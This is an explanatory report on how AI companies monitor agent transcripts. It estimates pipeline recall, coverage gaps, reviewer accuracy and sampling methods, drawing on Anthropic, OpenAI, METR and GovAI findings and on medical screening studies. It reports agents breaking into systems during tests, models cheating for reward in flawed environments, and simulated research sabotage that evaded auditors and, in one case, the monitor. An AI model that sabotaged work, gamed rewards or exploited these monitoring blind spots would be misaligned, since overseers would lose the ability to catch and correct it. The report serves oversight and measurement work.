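In November 2026, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research estimated what share of AI agents' work people review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 0.001% to 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding transcripts, based on 1,000 alerts from 10 to 100 million transcripts. For Anthropic, the estimate is about 0.0001% or less, which is at most about one transcript in a million.

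The Anthropic estimate uses newer figures than April's. Its monitors now flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. Combining these with the April figures for the filter and for reading gives a rough picture of the whole pipeline:

| Stage | Transcripts a week | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce | 50 to 100 million | – |
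| Monitors flag | 100,000 | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| The filter leaves | 5,000 | 5% |
| People read | 50 | 1% |

The 5,000 figure is the least certain, because Anthropic may have changed the filter since April. The share that people read would be higher if they now read more than 50.

The last row matters most for a review budget. On these figures, 99 of every 100 transcripts that two stages of software flagged as suspicious go unread. If a transcript takes 15 minutes to review, reading 50 takes 12.5 hours, about a third of one person's week. Reading all 5,000 would take 1,250 hours, a week's work for about 31 full-time reviewers, and reading all 100,000 flags would take about 625 reviewers. Thirty-one reviewers is a lot for a task that one person now does part-time, but it isn't impossible for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

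The small share of transcripts that people read supports Pistillo and colleagues' point that companies are handing over the review of AI work to AI. They also warn that people then lose sight of what agents do, but how much misbehaviour people miss can't be judged from the share alone, because it also depends on how well the monitor ranks transcripts. If 40 transcripts a week were harmful and all 40 were among the 50 that people read, reviewers would catch every one while reading only one transcript in a million. They would find almost nothing, even reading a hundred times as many, if the ranking were no better than chance.

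### Why recall multiplies across stages

A harmful transcript leads to action only if it gets through every stage. The pipeline has to cover it, the first monitor has to flag it, the filter has to keep it and the reader has to recognise it. The recall of the whole is the product of the four:

recall = coverage × first stage × filter × reader

Here is an illustration with 1,000 harmful transcripts. The rates are invented, though the 80% for the filter matches Anthropic's four out of five:

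| Stage | Share of harmful transcripts passed on | Left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.9 | 900 |
| First monitor | 0.9 | 810 |
| Filter and ranking | 0.8 | 648 |
| Reader | 0.5 | 324 |

Each stage in this example catches at least half of the harm that reaches it, and two stages perform very well, but the pipeline as a whole misses two-thirds of the harm. Overall recall would be about 11% if the filter's true rate were at the bottom of the interval from Anthropic's test, and about 40% if it were at the top.

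Multiplying the stages' rates also helps a designer decide which stage to improve. A perfect first monitor would raise overall recall only from 32% to 36%. Raising the readers' rate from 50% to 70%, perhaps by giving them more time per transcript, would raise overall recall to 45%. If the readers' rate stayed at 50%, overall recall couldn't exceed 50% even if every other stage were perfect.

Multiplying the stages' rates gives the exact overall rate only if the operator measures each rate on the harmful cases that the previous stage passed on. If the rates come from separate test sets, the product can be too high or too low. Suppose half of all harmful cases are accidents and half are sabotage. The monitor flags every accident and 60% of the sabotage, while the filter keeps 60% of the accidents and all the sabotage. Each stage has an average rate of 80%, so the product is 64%, but the true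 overall rate is 60%. If both stages instead caught every accident and 60% of the sabotage, the true overall rate would be 68%, with a recall of only 36% on sabotage.

Anthropic argues that missed attempts matter less because an agent with a harmful tendency would probably act on it more than once, and catching one attempt is enough to start an investigation. Suppose the agent has many opportunities and takes each with the same small probability. The chance that it makes exactly one attempt is then at most about 37%. Otherwise it never acts or acts at least twice. With an overall recall of 32%, the chance of catching at least one of two attempts is 54%, and for five attempts it is 85%.

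This works for harms that the company can still undo after the first few attempts. It also assumes that the misses are unrelated, but the monitor flagged both job deletions and the filter dropped both, apparently for the same reason. The filter would probably have dropped ten more as well. Repetition helps when a reader sometimes misses cases because of tiredness, but not when a rule discards a whole category or there is a gap in coverage.

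Coverage is hard to measure because the operator needs to know about traffic the monitor never received. OpenAI said in March that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and their safeguards, published a different estimate after working with access to OpenAI's internal systems. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring could apply to only about 75% to 94% of what its internal agents did when running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model.

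One figure covers coding traffic in March and the other covers all agent traffic from the strongest models months later, so they don't directly contradict each other. But an operator who put 0.999 into the formula when the right number was 0.75 would overstate the whole pipeline's recall by a third. If the right number was 0.75, recall would be zero for up to a quarter of the traffic, however good the later stages were.

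### What the companies report, and what outsiders can conclude

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues that outsiders can't judge either company's offline monitoring from what the company publishes. Each company reports one of the factors in the formula but not their product.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* observes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts written to resemble a misbehaving agent) but not how often those transcripts reach a human reader. The test with five planted transcripts only partly fills this gap, because it was very small and covered only one of the two filters. The figures for customers' conversations have the same gap. The 78% that Zhang and colleagues report for Claude's self-assessment covers only the first stage, so the share of harmful conversations that lead to a human decision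 must be lower unless reviewers also find cases another way.

OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. GovAI objects that employees may notice only the obvious cases. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases of misbehaviour, 20 are obvious, 80 are subtle, and employees report ten of the obvious ones. A monitor that flags all 20 obvious cases and eight subtle ones would catch every case employees reported but only 28% of the total. The comparison was worth making because a bad monitor could have failed it, but passing doesn't prove that a monitor is good.

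GovAI recommends that companies publish five things. Three go directly into the formula: the share of output they monitor in each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to people, and the share of those sent that reviewers escalate. The fourth is the time between an attack and its detection, which determines how much harm a review can still prevent. The fifth is a condition on the others, that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

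Anthropic's own test results show why the fifth matters. They cover the first stage only, for the monitor that also reads the prompt:

| What Anthropic tested the monitor on | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Five transcripts from the internal exercise | 5 of 5 |
| A difficult public benchmark | 87% |
| Real transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk | 5 of 7 |
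| The best strategy a METR tester devised in three weeks | About 0% |

The monitor did worse on the real transcripts than on the synthetic ones, although seven real transcripts are too few to tell us much about the difference. An earlier version had flagged 92% of the synthetic transcripts and six of the seven real ones. The newer version improved on the synthetic set but showed no sign of improvement on the real one. It also flagged 1% of ordinary traffic, up from 0.3%, which leaves more than three times as many flags for the filter to remove.

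The zero in the last row comes from a strategy that a skilled person designed on purpose. Anthropic thinks its models would be unlikely to find and use it unaided, so the zero doesn't mean that its agents are getting past the monitor. But an operator still needs separate recall figures for "the first stage" in the formula, covering accidents, careless rule-breaking and deliberate sabotage. Recall for sabotage is the hardest to estimate.

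METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report, which raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

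Recall matters because finding few serious incidents is reassuring only if the monitoring pipeline would have found more had there been more. At 32% recall, a pipeline would typically find one of three incidents, with a 31% chance of finding none. METR also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report.

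Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it offers an informed judgement of that document but doesn't measure the pipeline. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

### Searching 481 million old transcripts

A company can also search stored transcripts for one particular harm, as Anthropic did twice in 2026. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and led Anthropic to three of the four break-ins during cybersecurity tests, but missed the other one.

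The review was incomplete because the AI agent that selected transcripts with possible internet access had missed some. According to Anthropic, staff noticed this only while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The fourth incident was not in the 141,000 transcripts, so reading them more carefully would not have uncovered it.

The second search, the two-stage scan of about 481 million transcripts, did not assume which transcripts mattered. The original set was 0.03% as large. The second search included all transcripts from the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, along with training environments, the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts), and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access.

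The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts. People can't find harm that rare by ordinary reading, because at 15 minutes per transcript they would have needed 2.3 million hours to read just the 9.2 million that the first stage passed on.

Finding all four again is a useful but small check. Four out of four gives a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 100% for the search's detection rate, and Anthropic designed the search after it knew what the four had in common. The result is fairly good evidence that no other agent in those records did comparable damage over the internet, but it is little evidence about damage inside Anthropic's own network, because transcripts with no sign of internet access never reached the second stage.

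The search was possible because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. Anthropic said in its April report that it logged all reinforcement learning runs and most evaluations, even though its offline monitors didn't read them. Storing transcripts lets an operator later review those that no monitor has read, though it doesn't prevent harm.

### 133 million exchanges with the monitor switched off

Another retrospective search began because a setting had kept Anthropic's classifiers, which block help with biological weapons, from working on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025, but they did not work on the contractor platforms until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced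 around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with weak screening.

A flag intended only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to review. Each safeguard is supposed to catch what the other lets through, so a single fault should not disable both. If the flag had turned off only the blocking, reviewers would have received a stream of biology alerts from the contractor platforms, and someone would probably have asked why none of those exchanges had been blocked.

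Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and used Claude Sonnet 5 to go through every message the contractors had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from contractors whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the testers' transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with potential for both good and harmful use.

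Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is plausible, but people read only 92 transcripts from 133 million exchanges, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on how much of any misuse Sonnet 5 caught in its single pass. If there had been misuse, the review would have come as much as eleven months too late to prevent it.

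An average can also hide such a gap. If the contractor platforms carried 5% of Anthropic's traffic, leaving them out would lower overall coverage only from 100% to 95%, even though recall on those platforms was zero. A company should therefore report coverage separately for each platform and type of user, as GovAI recommends, and look first at the lowest figure.

Anthropic did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its first risk report, in February 2026. The company has since revised its assessment for that period from "very low" to "low", and it now sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", The Next Web reports. A list of monitored platforms can't reveal one that was left off, so a better check starts from the servers that run the models or from the billing records. For each source of traffic, software compares the number of exchanges the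 models produced with the number the monitor scored. The contractor platforms produced about 12 million exchanges a month, so a monthly comparison would have shown about 12 million exchanges produced and none scored.

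## How accurate the human reviewers are

In the calculations so far, reviewers were assumed to recognise 50% or 80% of the harmful cases they read. Actual rates can be far from either figure, depending on how well hidden the harm is and how often reviewers see harmful cases.

### A test with 90 minutes for each record

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (In November, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people catch sabotage when they have the full record and plenty of help. One expert researcher, standing in for a capable AI agent, answered ten new research questions honestly. For nine of them, the researcher then did the work again while trying to reach a wrong conclusion without getting caught. This gave 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. The sabotaged records contained 33 flaws, 17 of them serious enough to distort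 the main conclusion.

Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits of single records, with 90 minutes of active work for each. They had the final report, the code, and a log of commands and file changes. In most audits they also had two reviews written by Claude Opus 4.8, and they could use other AI agents and run as many experiments as they liked. They knew the chance of sabotage was 50%. Each auditor gave a probability of sabotage and five guesses about what was wrong. A guess earned full credit if its proposed fix would have repaired the flaw, and half credit if it was partly right.

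The auditors' probabilities hardly separated sabotaged records from honest ones. The AUC was 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors may have done no better than chance.

| Auditor's probability of sabotage | Sabotaged records flagged | Honest records flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or more | 45 of 55 | 36 of 49 | 1.1 |
| 50% or more | 30 of 55 | 17 of 49 | 1.6 |
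| 70% or more | 12 of 55 | 10 of 49 | 1.1 |

Even at the 50% cut-off, an auditor's flag multiplies the odds that a record contains sabotage by only 1.6. If 1% of records contained sabotage, more than 98 of every 100 flagged records would contain none.

Auditors did no better at saying what was wrong. They fully identified the flaw in 17% of 155 chances and partly identified it in another 9%. Nobody found any part of 16 of the 33 flaws. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified the same serious flaw, but none of the five found the other two serious ones. Radiologists have this problem too, and *Why we still miss breast cancers* lists stopping after the first finding among the causes of missed tumours.

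The best AI models, working alone, scored higher than people with AI help:

| Auditor | AUC | Flaws identified, one report | Flaws identified, better of two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 0.59 | 21.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 32.6% | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 37.1% | 45.5% |

These models were at a disadvantage because they couldn't run experiments, but they were also newer than any model the people could use. There were only ten research questions, so the models' lead could be due to chance.

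The comparison with Opus 4.8 is more worrying, because most auditors had its two reviews in front of them. A single review scored 27.9% on the serious flaws, and the better answer from the two scored 38.2%. The auditors scored 25.2%, so they evidently rejected or overlooked correct diagnoses in the reviews. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a similar result in medicine. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

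Taking the better of two auditors' answers on each flaw raised the score from 21.9% to 33.9%, and taking the best answer from all three to six auditors raised it to 47.0%. Two auditors would have reached about 39% if every flaw had been equally easy to find and their misses had been unrelated. The actual gain was smaller because almost no one found some of the flaws. These gains also depend on someone being able to tell which diagnosis is right. The auditors' own confidence did little to identify it, with a median of 30% for correct suggestions and 20% for the rest.

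All of this sabotage came from one skilled person who already knew the honest answer and was trying to avoid detection. An agent that carelessly deletes files, or a user who openly asks for a phishing email, should be much easier to recognise. Reviewers' recall, like the first monitor's, therefore needs a separate figure for each kind of harm. It may be very low for deliberate sabotage by an expert.

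### Why people miss what they rarely see

Shenoy's auditors expected sabotage half the time. Reviewers of ordinary traffic expect very little of it, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured how often radiologists miss cancers in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to radiologists who expected to see cancer often.

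Evans and colleagues acknowledge that rarity was not the only difference between the clinic and the laboratory. But reviewers were probably more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and this should have reduced misses there.

Airport security shows the same pattern. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which agents looked for weapons in five sets of X-rayed bags. Weapons were common only in the fourth set. The agents found a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

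When targets are rare, people seem to need much more evidence before they report one, but they remain about as good at telling targets from other items. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found this in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Smaller studies found larger shifts in how much evidence people needed, so the average shift may be an overestimate.

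The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. The opposite happens in some classification tasks without feedback, where people start to count milder examples as clear ones become rarer. Reviewing a transcript involves both searching for a bad moment and classifying a borderline one, and reviewers often never learn whether they were right, so their standards could drift in either direction.

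### What ranking does about it

A ranked queue gives reviewers a much higher share of harmful cases than random sampling does. In the worked example, a reviewer who reads 160 random conversations a day would see a harmful one about every 62 working days. If the 160 conversations came from above cut-off B, the reviewer would see about nine harmful ones a day.

That only partly solves the problem. About 5.7% of the conversations above B are harmful, which is close to the 2% to 5% that most of the experiments pooled by Caruso and colleagues used as their low-prevalence condition. Three-quarters of the 40 conversations above cut-off A are harmful, but only 3% of the next 1,020 are, so a reviewer who works down the list soon learns to expect harmless conversations. If reviewers will finish the day's batch anyway and no case in it is urgent, software can shuffle it first. The visual search results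 suggest that this would help, but those experiments didn't test it.

Reviewers can also miss rare kinds of target even when targets are common overall. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that half of the searches had something to find, but players spotted the 30 rarest items 27% of the time. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

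A reviewer who sees spam and fraud all day may therefore miss the year's only serious request for help with a biological weapon. Reserving review time for severe categories, as suggested for the queue, could make reviews more accurate as well as faster if a specialist reads those cases together.

### Trusting the monitor too much or too little

Reviewers' judgement also depends on the monitor's output. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when it is wrong. In the medical studies Sánchez reviews, accuracy fell sharply when an AI system made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and wrong advice misled even doctors with training in AI. The evidence comes from small or non-randomised studies, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

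People who rely on software for a long time may also lose some of the skill they need to correct it. In one before-and-after study, the rate at which doctors detected adenomas (growths that can turn into bowel cancer) without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely.

Automation bias can lead reviewers to confirm a false flag and punish a harmless user. It can also make them miss real harm. If the monitor's explanation points to one suspicious command that turns out to be harmless, the reviewer may close the case without checking the rest of the transcript.

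Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing correct flags. At cut-off B, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading the conversation would be right 94% of the time. Approval prompts for coding agents led to a similar habit. People refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had seen.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed monitors' flags as false positives, and that flawed training environments had stayed in use longer than they should have. These environments are the tasks on which its models practise, and the company uses automated monitors to find flaws in them. Some flaws let a model cheat for a reward, and Anthropic has found that environments with such flaws contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and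 a person had to judge each flag. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened or why. Overload, earlier false alarms, and unclear criteria are all plausible causes. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work with the owners of the environments to make the flags more precise, so its remedies address more than one of these causes.

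### A trial that let a score decide how many people looked

European guidelines for breast screening recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that staff shortages make this hard to sustain in several countries. The Swedish MASAI trial, which was randomised, tested whether software could use scores to decide which scans needed a second reader.

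Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read scans that scored 10, and one read the others. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk scans.

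| Result | AI support | Two radiologists for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The AI group also needed 44% less reading, according to Sánchez, or roughly 1.1 readings per scan instead of two.

*Interval cancers* are those that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Counting them makes it possible to calculate recall, which is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The trial was designed to show that AI support wouldn't raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its aim but didn't show a reduction.

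Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early could still help, but the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis. Similarly, a rise in confirmed cases at an AI company doesn't prove that serious harm is getting through less often.

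The result supports giving a second reading only to scans with high scores. It can't show how much of the benefit came from that choice and how much from the marks on the scans. At least one radiologist looked at every scan, so the result also doesn't support leaving cases unread, as AI companies do with nearly all transcripts.

Two other differences matter even more. Unlike tumours, people who misuse an AI service can change how they ask in order to get a lower score. Hospitals can also count their misses, because a missed cancer usually becomes known eventually, but a missed case of misuse may never be discovered. The operator then has to measure reviewers' accuracy some other way.

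### Planted cases

The most direct way to test reviewers is to give them cases with known answers. Evans and colleagues planted scans among radiologists' cases and suggest making this a routine audit. No radiologist reported noticing that a planted scan was out of place, and software revealed that it was planted only when someone tried to file an abnormal report. A review team needs the same protection so that a planted case can't lead to a real suspension. It should also plant harmless cases to see whether reviewers flag everything.

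In the worked example, reading five planted harmful conversations a day would take about 15 minutes and give 100 results in 20 working days. If reviewers recognised 50 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for their recall would be about 40% to 60%. Anthropic's test with five planted transcripts did not measure reviewers' recall.

Airports already plant targets for their screeners. In *threat image projection*, software adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also make people better at finding real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary searches raised detection in the ordinary ones. When there were two kinds of target, though,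 detection improved mainly for the kind the researchers planted more often.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve sensitivity over double reading. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier experiments in which the only remedy that worked was bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but these also raised false alarms.

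Planting cases is therefore well supported as a way to measure reviewers' performance, but only moderately supported as a way to improve detection. A few planted cases measure normal performance, but planting enough to keep reviewers alert changes that performance. A team that plants many cases should assume its recall will fall if it stops.

### Second readings

A second reviewer should judge the case without knowing the first one's verdict. Laboratory evidence on double reading is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which it reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. Two readers can also still miss many cases. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Germany's screening programme, which uses two readers, detected only about 70% of cancers. The best evidence for a second reviewer comes from the auditing study, in which the share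 of flaws identified rose by half when a second report was added.

Flagging a case whenever either reader is suspicious would produce many false alarms. At the 50% cut-off, the auditors flagged 55% of sabotaged records and 35% of honest ones. If auditors' errors were unrelated, at least one of two auditors would flag 79% of the sabotaged records and 57% of the honest ones. Second readings work better when each reviewer has to name a specific problem that a third person can check.

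As in MASAI, reviewers can use the score to decide which cases are worth a second reading. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of harmful conversations and never flag a harmless one. Suppose also that the second reader is as good as the first and that their misses are unrelated. Above cut-off A, the first readers would dismiss 16 conversations a day, six of them harmful. Rereading those 16 takes 48 minutes and recovers about five harmful conversations. Rereading the 996 conversations dismissed between A and B takes about 50 hours and recovers another five.

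Blind second readings also give a rough estimate of how many harmful conversations reviewers miss, without planting known examples. Suppose two people read the same 500 conversations and find 20 and 18 harmful ones, with 15 in common. The first reader found 15 of the second's 18, which suggests that the first reader catches about 83% of harmful conversations. The true figure is probably lower, because both readers tend to miss the same difficult cases.

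### What reviewers see and how long they read

It is still unclear whether reviewers should see the monitor's score. The studies of automation bias are a reason to hide it, but the radiologists in MASAI saw the AI's scores and did well. In ScreenTrustCAD, another breast screening study, radiologists didn't see the AI result, and scans above a set score went to a joint discussion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. None of the studies cited here tested the same reviewers with and without the score on AI transcripts.

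A reasonable compromise is to have reviewers record a first verdict before they see the score and explanation, and then let them change it. Sánchez suggests, as a hypothesis, that doctors similarly form their own view before consulting the software. Shuffling the batch also matters, because a case's place in the queue would otherwise reveal its score. Reviewing very long transcripts without the explanation may take too long. Reviewers could then start with the passages the monitor flagged, but should also read some it didn't.

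Reviewers also need access to the full transcript, because a summary leaves out whatever the summarising model overlooked. Even at the 96% accuracy that Anthropic's staff found, about 42 of 1,060 summaries a day would be inadequate. Full access isn't enough by itself, since Shenoy's auditors had the complete record and still missed most of the flaws. If reviewers opened the full transcript for a random share of the cases they would close from the summary, they could measure how often the summary misled them.

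Adding a second reviewer is a better use of time than giving the first reviewer longer. In the auditing study, one person identified 20.9% of serious flaws after 30 minutes and 25.2% after 90. Combining three people's 30-minute answers, which also took 90 minutes of work in total, gave 39.0%. Shenoy and colleagues made this comparison afterwards, and the auditors had all planned for 90 minutes, so it only suggests that short reviews by several people work better.

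Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, but this doesn't establish how many hours someone can review in a day. A team can look for its own limit by comparing the share of planted cases that reviewers catch early and late in a shift. With 100 planted cases split evenly between the two, a drop would have to be about 20 percentage points to stand out from chance. With 400 cases, or four months of planting at the same rate, a drop of about 10 points would be enough.

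## Adding random checks to measure misses and deter evasion

To estimate how much real harm the ranking leaves unread, reviewers have to read a random sample of the cases it would have excluded from review. Planted cases can't provide this estimate, because they only measure how much harm reviewers recognise in what they read. Random checks also make a monitor harder to avoid, because a low score no longer guarantees that a case goes unread.

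### Misses that leave no record

Reviewers of a ranked queue judge only the cases near the top. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A court wants to predict whether a defendant would miss the trial or commit another crime if released, but nobody finds out if the judge keeps the defendant in jail. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from medical testing, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

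In the worked example, the 40 harmful conversations below cut-off B leave no record. If the operator compares the monitor's flags with the reviewers' verdicts, the monitor will seem to have caught every known harmful conversation, although its true recall is 60%.

Retraining can make this worse. If the operator treats unread conversations as harmless, those 40 become training examples of harmless behaviour. They are a tiny share of the data but 40% of the harm, and the monitor already scores these kinds of harm too low. Leaving unread conversations out of the training data avoids the false labels, but the monitor still gets no examples of what it missed.

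Statistical corrections usually use labelled cases to represent similar unlabelled ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that these methods often can't handle selective labels, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. One obstacle is that the methods require every kind of case to have some chance of being labelled, but low-scoring conversations in a ranked queue have none.

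*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming that such a chance exists and that the choice of cases doesn't depend on unrecorded information about the outcome. A judge may break the second assumption by acting on something unrecorded from a conversation with the defendant. The operator of a review queue is better placed than a court because software can choose some cases at random with known odds, which makes both assumptions hold by design.

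Anthropic's search of its contractor platforms had the same blind spot, since The Next Web reports human review only of transcripts that Claude Sonnet 5 had flagged.

Blocking also leaves some outcomes unobserved. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender, who learns whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. An AI company, by contrast, still has the text of a blocked request, so a reviewer can judge it without releasing anything. If the software blocks all 1,060 conversations above cut-off B, reading a random 200 of them takes ten hours and measures precision to within about three percentage points, though it doesn't show what those users would have done next.

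### Why a simple random sample finds almost nothing

Measuring misses is much harder than measuring wrongful blocks. Suppose reviewers read the top 1,060 conversations and then a random 3,000 of the remaining 998,940. At three minutes per conversation, the random sample takes 150 hours to read, nearly three times as long as the ranked conversations. A sample of that size would contain 0.12 harmful conversations on average, and 89% of such samples would contain none.

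Finding no harmful conversations in a random sample is weak evidence that the ranked reading misses few. If more than about one in 1,000 of the remaining conversations were harmful, a sample of 3,000 would have less than a 5% chance of containing none. The operator can therefore rule out higher rates with about 95% confidence, but the ranked reading could still be missing about 1,000 harmful conversations a day. It could be catching anywhere from 6% to 100% of all harmful conversations.

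Reviewers' false alarms also distort the estimate. If reviewers wrongly judge one in 1,000 harmless conversations to be harmful, the sample will produce, on average, about three false finds and 0.12 true ones. A second person therefore has to confirm every find before anyone uses it in an estimate.

Anthropic used some reading of this kind to check the Claude models that monitored its training and graded its behaviour tests. According to its April risk report, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by text search or by other methods that ignored the models' scores, and didn't see many important misses. If they read for 40 hours, took 15 minutes per transcript and chose a third at random, they read about 53 random transcripts. Finding no misses in 53 transcripts would only rule out misses in more than about 6% of transcripts.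 A sample of that size is large enough to expose a monitor that fails often, but too small to expose one that misses rare sabotage.

### Sampling where misses are more likely

Reviewers find far more harmful conversations if they sample just below the point where they normally stop. The 9,020 conversations between cut-offs B and C include 20 harmful ones, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain an average of 6.7.

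Those finds can't simply go into the total, because reviewers read only a third of that range. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which two statisticians published in 1952, corrects for this by weighting each find by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated number of harmful cases = sum, over all finds, of 1 ÷ (chance that the case was selected)

Here is the calculation for reviewers who read everything above B and 3,000 conversations from each of the lower ranges, assuming that they recognise all the harm they read:

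| Score | Conversations | Read | Harmful ones found, on average | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above B | 1,060 | 1,060 | 60 | 1 |
| B to C | 9,020 | 3,000 | 6.7 | 3 |
| Below C | 989,920 | 3,000 | 0.06 | 330 |

If reviewers find seven harmful conversations between B and C, the estimate for that range is 21, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 39. Adding the 60 above B gives 81, so the ranked reading finds at most about 74% of harmful conversations.

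The estimate of harmful conversations below C is right on average but too noisy to be useful on any given day. About 94% of samples contain no harmful conversation and give an estimate of zero. Most of the others contain one and give an estimate of 330, when the true number is 20. Mistaking one harmless conversation for a harmful one also adds 330 to the estimate. Sampling for longer helps only slowly. Even if reviewers read 100 random conversations below C every day for 250 working days and found nothing harmful, there could still be about 119 harmful conversations a day. The operator should report that figure as an upper limit and shouldn't add a guess to the total.

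The operator can measure misses above C with a tenth of the review budget. Suppose it takes 106 reads a day from the bottom of the ranked queue and uses them on a random sample of everything unread above C. If harmful conversations are spread evenly between A and B, reviewers will miss about three a day that they would otherwise have read. After 60 working days, they will have found about 16 harmful conversations in the sample, each representing 86 above C. That gives an estimate of 23 misses a day, with an interval of about 13 to 37. Since reviewers recognise only some of the harm they read, the operator should also divide the estimate by their recall on planted cases. At 80% recall, 23 apparent misses would mean about 29 real ones.

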